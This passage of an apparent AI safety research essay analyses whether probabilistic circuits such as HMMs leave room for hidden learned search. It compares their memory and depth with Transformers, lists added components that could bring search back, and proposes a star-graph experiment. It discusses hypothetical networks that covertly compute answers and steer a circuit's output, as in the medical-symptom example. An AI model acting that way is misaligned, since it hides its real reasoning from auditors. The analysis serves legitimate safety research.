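The largest HMM in the Monarch experiments had 2^19 (524,288) hidden states. If training turned it into a deterministic automaton, in which the text so far determines the current state, that state could hold log₂ 2^19 = 19 bits, and the automaton would update it once per symbol.

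Even this overstates the room for search. In an HMM, the next state depends on the current state but not directly on the symbol that state emitted. To react to every symbol, the automaton must include the latest symbol in its state. Storing one of 27 symbols takes 4.75 bits, which leaves about 14 for everything else.

An HMM with 524,288 states couldn't record where the boxes are in a small Sokoban puzzle, let alone the walls, the player or a plan, because four identical boxes can stand on an open 8 × 8 floor in 635,376 ways. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied carries 19,200 numbers from step to step on a 10 × 10 board and passes them through nine layers before each move. A simple encoding of a chess position, with 13 possibilities for each of 64 squares, takes 237 bits. An HMM would need 2^237 states to hold it, because each doubling of the number of states adds only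 one bit.

The forward algorithm keeps a probability for each of the 524,288 hidden states, so in a loose sense it represents many candidates at once and weighs them against the evidence. But designers specified that comparison, and its score is always probability under the model. Each update only multiplies the numbers by fixed weights and adds the results. It can't test which of two numbers is larger and then do something different, as the Sokoban network does when a strong path suppresses a weak one.

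The past and future of a text can share at most 19 bits of information under this HMM, whatever the probabilities are. Trained circuits may also use much less than their limit. In Shao and Liu's image circuits, the two parts of a crop shared an average of 3.62 bits out of a possible 11.

An HMM of this size therefore has little room for learned search. The estimate is less informative about circuits with other shapes, which can pass information across many different splits, although the number of terms at each split sets a similar limit. The limited size of the HMM's state also keeps it from holding much information from earlier in a long text, which is one reason these circuits trail neural networks.

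### Long chains of dependent steps

A circuit for a long sequence can be very deep, but a much shallower circuit can compute the same probabilities. The HMM circuit for 1,024 symbols, for example, has more than a thousand layers, whereas a large Transformer may have 80. Computing these probabilities therefore doesn't require a long computation in which each step uses the result of the one before, even though the HMM circuit's depth seems to leave room for one.

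For an HMM, each step is multiplication by a matrix of transition and emission probabilities. Matrix multiplication is associative, so we can group the steps in pairs:

M₁M₂M₃M₄ = (M₁M₂)(M₃M₄).

In the model of wet and dry spells, a spell continues from one day to the next with probability 0.8. Over two days with no weather records, the matrix product gives a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 that the spell at the end is the same kind as the one at the start. Multiplying that matrix by itself covers four days and gives 0.68² + 0.32² ≈ 0.565. This takes two rounds of multiplication, and ten rounds would cover 1,024 days.

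Hassan, Särkkä and García-Fernández (2021), in *Temporal Parallelization of Inference in Hidden Markov Models*, used this to run the forward–backward and Viterbi algorithms on T symbols in a number of parallel rounds proportional to log T. This requires more total arithmetic, because multiplying two dense D × D matrices in the ordinary way takes about D³ operations, compared with D² for one step of the forward algorithm. For 2^19 states, that is about 10^17 operations instead of 3 × 10^11.

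Valiant, Skyum, Berkowitz and Rackoff proved a general result of this kind for arithmetic circuits in 1983, and *Arithmetic circuits* (2010) gives a simpler proof of a slightly weaker version. Yin and Zhao (2024), in *On the Expressive Power of Tree-Structured Probabilistic Circuits*, adapted the method so that the shallow circuit is also smooth and decomposable. It works by doubling:

1. First rewrite the circuit so that every node has at most two children. Suppose we have already computed all the functions we need over at most m variables.
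2. Take a node v that covers more than m variables but at most 2m. Somewhere below it are product nodes t that cover more than m variables, although each of their children covers at most m.
3. Every term in v's polynomial passes through exactly one of these product nodes, so f_v = Σ_t f_t · ∂f_v/∂f_t. The derivative is the same kind that the downward pass computes.
4. The two children of t and the derivative each cover at most m variables, so we can get f_v from earlier results with a few more layers.

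Doubling m from 1 to n takes about log₂ n rounds. *Some Lower Bound Results for Set-Multilinear Arithmetic Computations* (2015) gives a size of at most about s³ · log n for a closely related class of circuits, where s is the original size. A circuit with a million edges could grow to 10^18 or more, so the result describes what circuits can compute but isn't a practical way to build them. Yin and Zhao state a size proportional to n³ for n variables, but that can't hold for every circuit of polynomial size. For example, a circuit with n⁴ independent weights would not fit within that size.

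The result limits hidden computation that needs many sequential steps. Computer scientists believe that some problems with fast step-by-step solutions can't be solved in far fewer steps by working in parallel, because each step depends on the one before. If they are right, no small probabilistic circuit can solve those problems exactly, even if it has many layers. But many searches don't need many sequential steps. A system can examine a million candidates in parallel and then pick the best in a few rounds.

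The result also doesn't give circuits an advantage over Transformers, whose depth doesn't grow with the input. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that a single forward pass therefore can't be expected to run a search whose length grows with the difficulty of the problem. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) notes that fixed-depth Transformers can't follow every finite automaton over texts of unlimited length, under standard conjectures. An HMM with enough states can, because its hidden state can track the automaton's state.

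A Transformer's fixed depth matters much less when its inputs are limited in length. Merrill and Sabharwal show that 32 layers are enough to follow an automaton over 107 symbols, or to decide whether two nodes are connected in a graph of 128 nodes. With 80 layers, the limits rise to 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion nodes. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a Transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead in a graph, which is 513 steps for 12 layers.

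These results show what a model could do with suitable weights, but not whether training would produce those weights. Ma and Sojoudi also prove that gradient-based training can teach a two-layer Transformer depth-first search, which follows one path until it gets stuck and then backs up. But this search isn't hidden, because the training data include the steps and the model writes out each move.

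The more important differences lie elsewhere:

| | HMM | Fixed-depth Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow any finite automaton over unlimited text | yes, with enough states | no, under standard conjectures |
| Return to an earlier part of the input | no, each symbol enters once | yes, in every layer |
| Information passed from past to future | at most log₂ of the number of states | can grow with the length of the text |
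| Change course after comparing two computed numbers | no | yes |

A search over a graph described in the input benefits from the last three. These are better reasons than depth to expect less learned search in a circuit than in a Transformer.

### How search could return

Few proposed systems consist of a circuit alone. The table lists four components that designers might add and, for each, what they would train and on what signal.

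| Component | What someone trains | Training signal | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure proposer | a network that writes circuit graphs | likelihood of the data under the fitted circuit | before any query |
| Weight-setting network | a network that turns an input into circuit weights | probability of the correct output given the input | for each new input |
| Neural partner | a language model or a policy | prediction of the next token or action, sometimes followed by rewards | at every token or action |
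| Solver for hard queries | nothing, or a network that guides the solver | probability or value of the solution found | for each hard query |

A structure proposer such as SymCircuit gets a higher reward for any better graph, so internal search would help it. Hubinger and colleagues single out systems that learn to design architectures, because one compact policy has to produce good designs for many problems, and search is a compact way to do that. But the proposer never sees a query and has influence only through the graph it chooses. On the smaller SymCircuit dataset, that choice consisted of three to six decisions. A learned proposer is also easy to avoid, since many circuits use fixed layouts or simple hand-written learning algorithms.

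A network that sets the circuit's weights for each input brings back much more of the pressure toward hidden search. If the circuit models only one output variable, it can shrink to a single leaf, and the network then computes the whole answer. Training favors any computation that makes that answer accurate, including search. A larger circuit does more of the computation, but only for the variables it models. Networks that set the weights of a circuit with continuous hidden variables are less of a concern because they don't run when the circuit answers queries.

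The same pressure arises if a network translates text or images into the circuit's variables. Suppose a network reads a medical report and lists symptoms, from which a circuit infers a diagnosis. If designers train the network on the accuracy of that diagnosis, it can improve its score by working out the diagnosis itself and choosing symptoms that lead the circuit to it. Training the network only to match symptoms labelled by doctors would weaken that incentive.

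Adding a circuit such as Ctrl-G's HMM to a neural network doesn't change how the network is trained, so any pressure toward hidden search from that training remains. Trifle's proposals likewise come from a network trained on recorded actions, some of which may have come from planning.

Hand-written solvers for MAP and marginal MAP queries search openly and need no training. But these queries can take exponential time, so engineers have a reason to add a network that suggests promising branches. Training would reward the network for good suggestions, which it could learn to make by looking ahead.

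Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a hard-coded search may reduce the benefit of a learned one. Leela gives reason not to rely on this, since its network learned to look ahead from the output of a hard-coded search. The same could happen if engineers found a large circuit too slow and trained a network to imitate its answers. The network would then learn to approximate the posterior that the circuit computes exactly.

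### Readable arithmetic and unlabelled weights

Even a pure circuit may be opaque, because a large one has hundreds of millions of unlabelled weights, and people can't read the content of a neural network's weights. The circuit's inference procedure is easy to read, but so are the programs that train and run a neural network. The circuit's limits on depth and memory may not help much either, since nobody knows how much depth or memory a harmful plan would need.

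The argument that exact inference removes the pressure toward hidden search concerns how the system computes an answer, not whether people understand the model. If a circuit gives an alarming probability, that probability follows from its joint distribution. With a separate inference network, the cause could also be an error in the network or a learned process that steers its answers. A circuit rules out both because it has no such network. An auditor can also check the circuit's inference program once, and the check holds for whatever weights it later uses.

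Exact inference also helps us read the weights. In the traffic circuit, we can compute that rain has probability 0.9 when the hidden variable is 1 and 0.2 when it is 2, which suggests the labels "wet" and "dry". We can do the same for any hidden state in an HMM by computing the exact probability of each possible next word. In a neural network, researchers have to find a useful representation and then check that the network uses it, as they did for chess and Sokoban.

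But labelling states by hand doesn't scale easily. At one minute each, 524,288 states would take a person about 8,700 hours, or more than four working years. Many states might have no simple description, and the meaning of a text may depend on a mixture of thousands of them. Squared circuits with negative weights make the task even harder.

The objection is therefore right about content. If the data include manipulation, an accurate circuit will assign probability to manipulative text, and exact inference will compute that probability without marking the text as dangerous. The reply is right only that exact inference gets answers from the model without a separate learned process.

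### A test with star graphs

Xu and colleagues' star graphs could also test whether circuits learn look-ahead when the data reward it. One version would use graphs with two branches of three to five nodes. Each training sequence would list the edges in random order, with one symbol per edge, followed by the node at the end of one branch and the first node on that branch. The experiment would then have four steps:

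1. Train HMMs of increasing size, circuits with other vtrees and a small Transformer on the same sequences, and keep some graphs out of training.
2. On the unseen graphs, use an exact conditional query to find the probability each circuit gives to the correct first node. Choosing blindly between the two branches gives 0.5.
3. If a circuit does better, compute the exact posterior of its hidden state after each edge and check whether it records partial paths.
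4. Condition on a hidden state that records a different partial path, and check whether the answer changes to match.

The number of graphs helps distinguish memorizing from computing. With three nodes per branch, there are seven labels and 7!/2 = 2,520 graphs. A hand-built HMM with fewer than 300,000 states can track the set of edges seen so far and the latest edge, so an exact solution fits within 2^19 states.

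With five nodes per branch there are 11!/2, or about 20 million, graphs. Five unconnected edges alone can occur in 332,640 ways, and a deterministic automaton also has to record which of the five came last. This takes about 1.7 million states, so an HMM with 2^19 (about 524,000) states could not act as a deterministic automaton that solves the task exactly.

If a circuit records partial paths, that would not be enough to show look-ahead, because the circuit also needs them to predict the remaining edges. Each sequence in a control set should therefore end with a first node chosen at random from the two branches. If circuits trained on the control set record the same partial paths, the correct answers didn't cause them.

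The reward for the correct answer is also small. With five nodes per branch, a perfect model has an average loss of about 32 nats per sequence, almost all of it from the random order and labels of the edges. Guessing the final symbol adds only ln 2 = 0.69 nats. A second run should train the circuits on the final symbol alone, as Xu and colleagues did with their models. This would directly reward accuracy on a conditional query, which ordinary likelihood training rewards only as part of fitting the whole sequence.

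If the HMMs failed where the Transformer succeeded, the cause could be a lack of memory, a weak training signal or a poor local optimum. Starting training from the hand-built HMM's weights, with increasing amounts of random noise added, would help to tell these apart. If the HMM returned to the hand-built solution only when the noise was small, that solution would be stable but hard to discover, much as with the six-step problems that the language models failed to solve.
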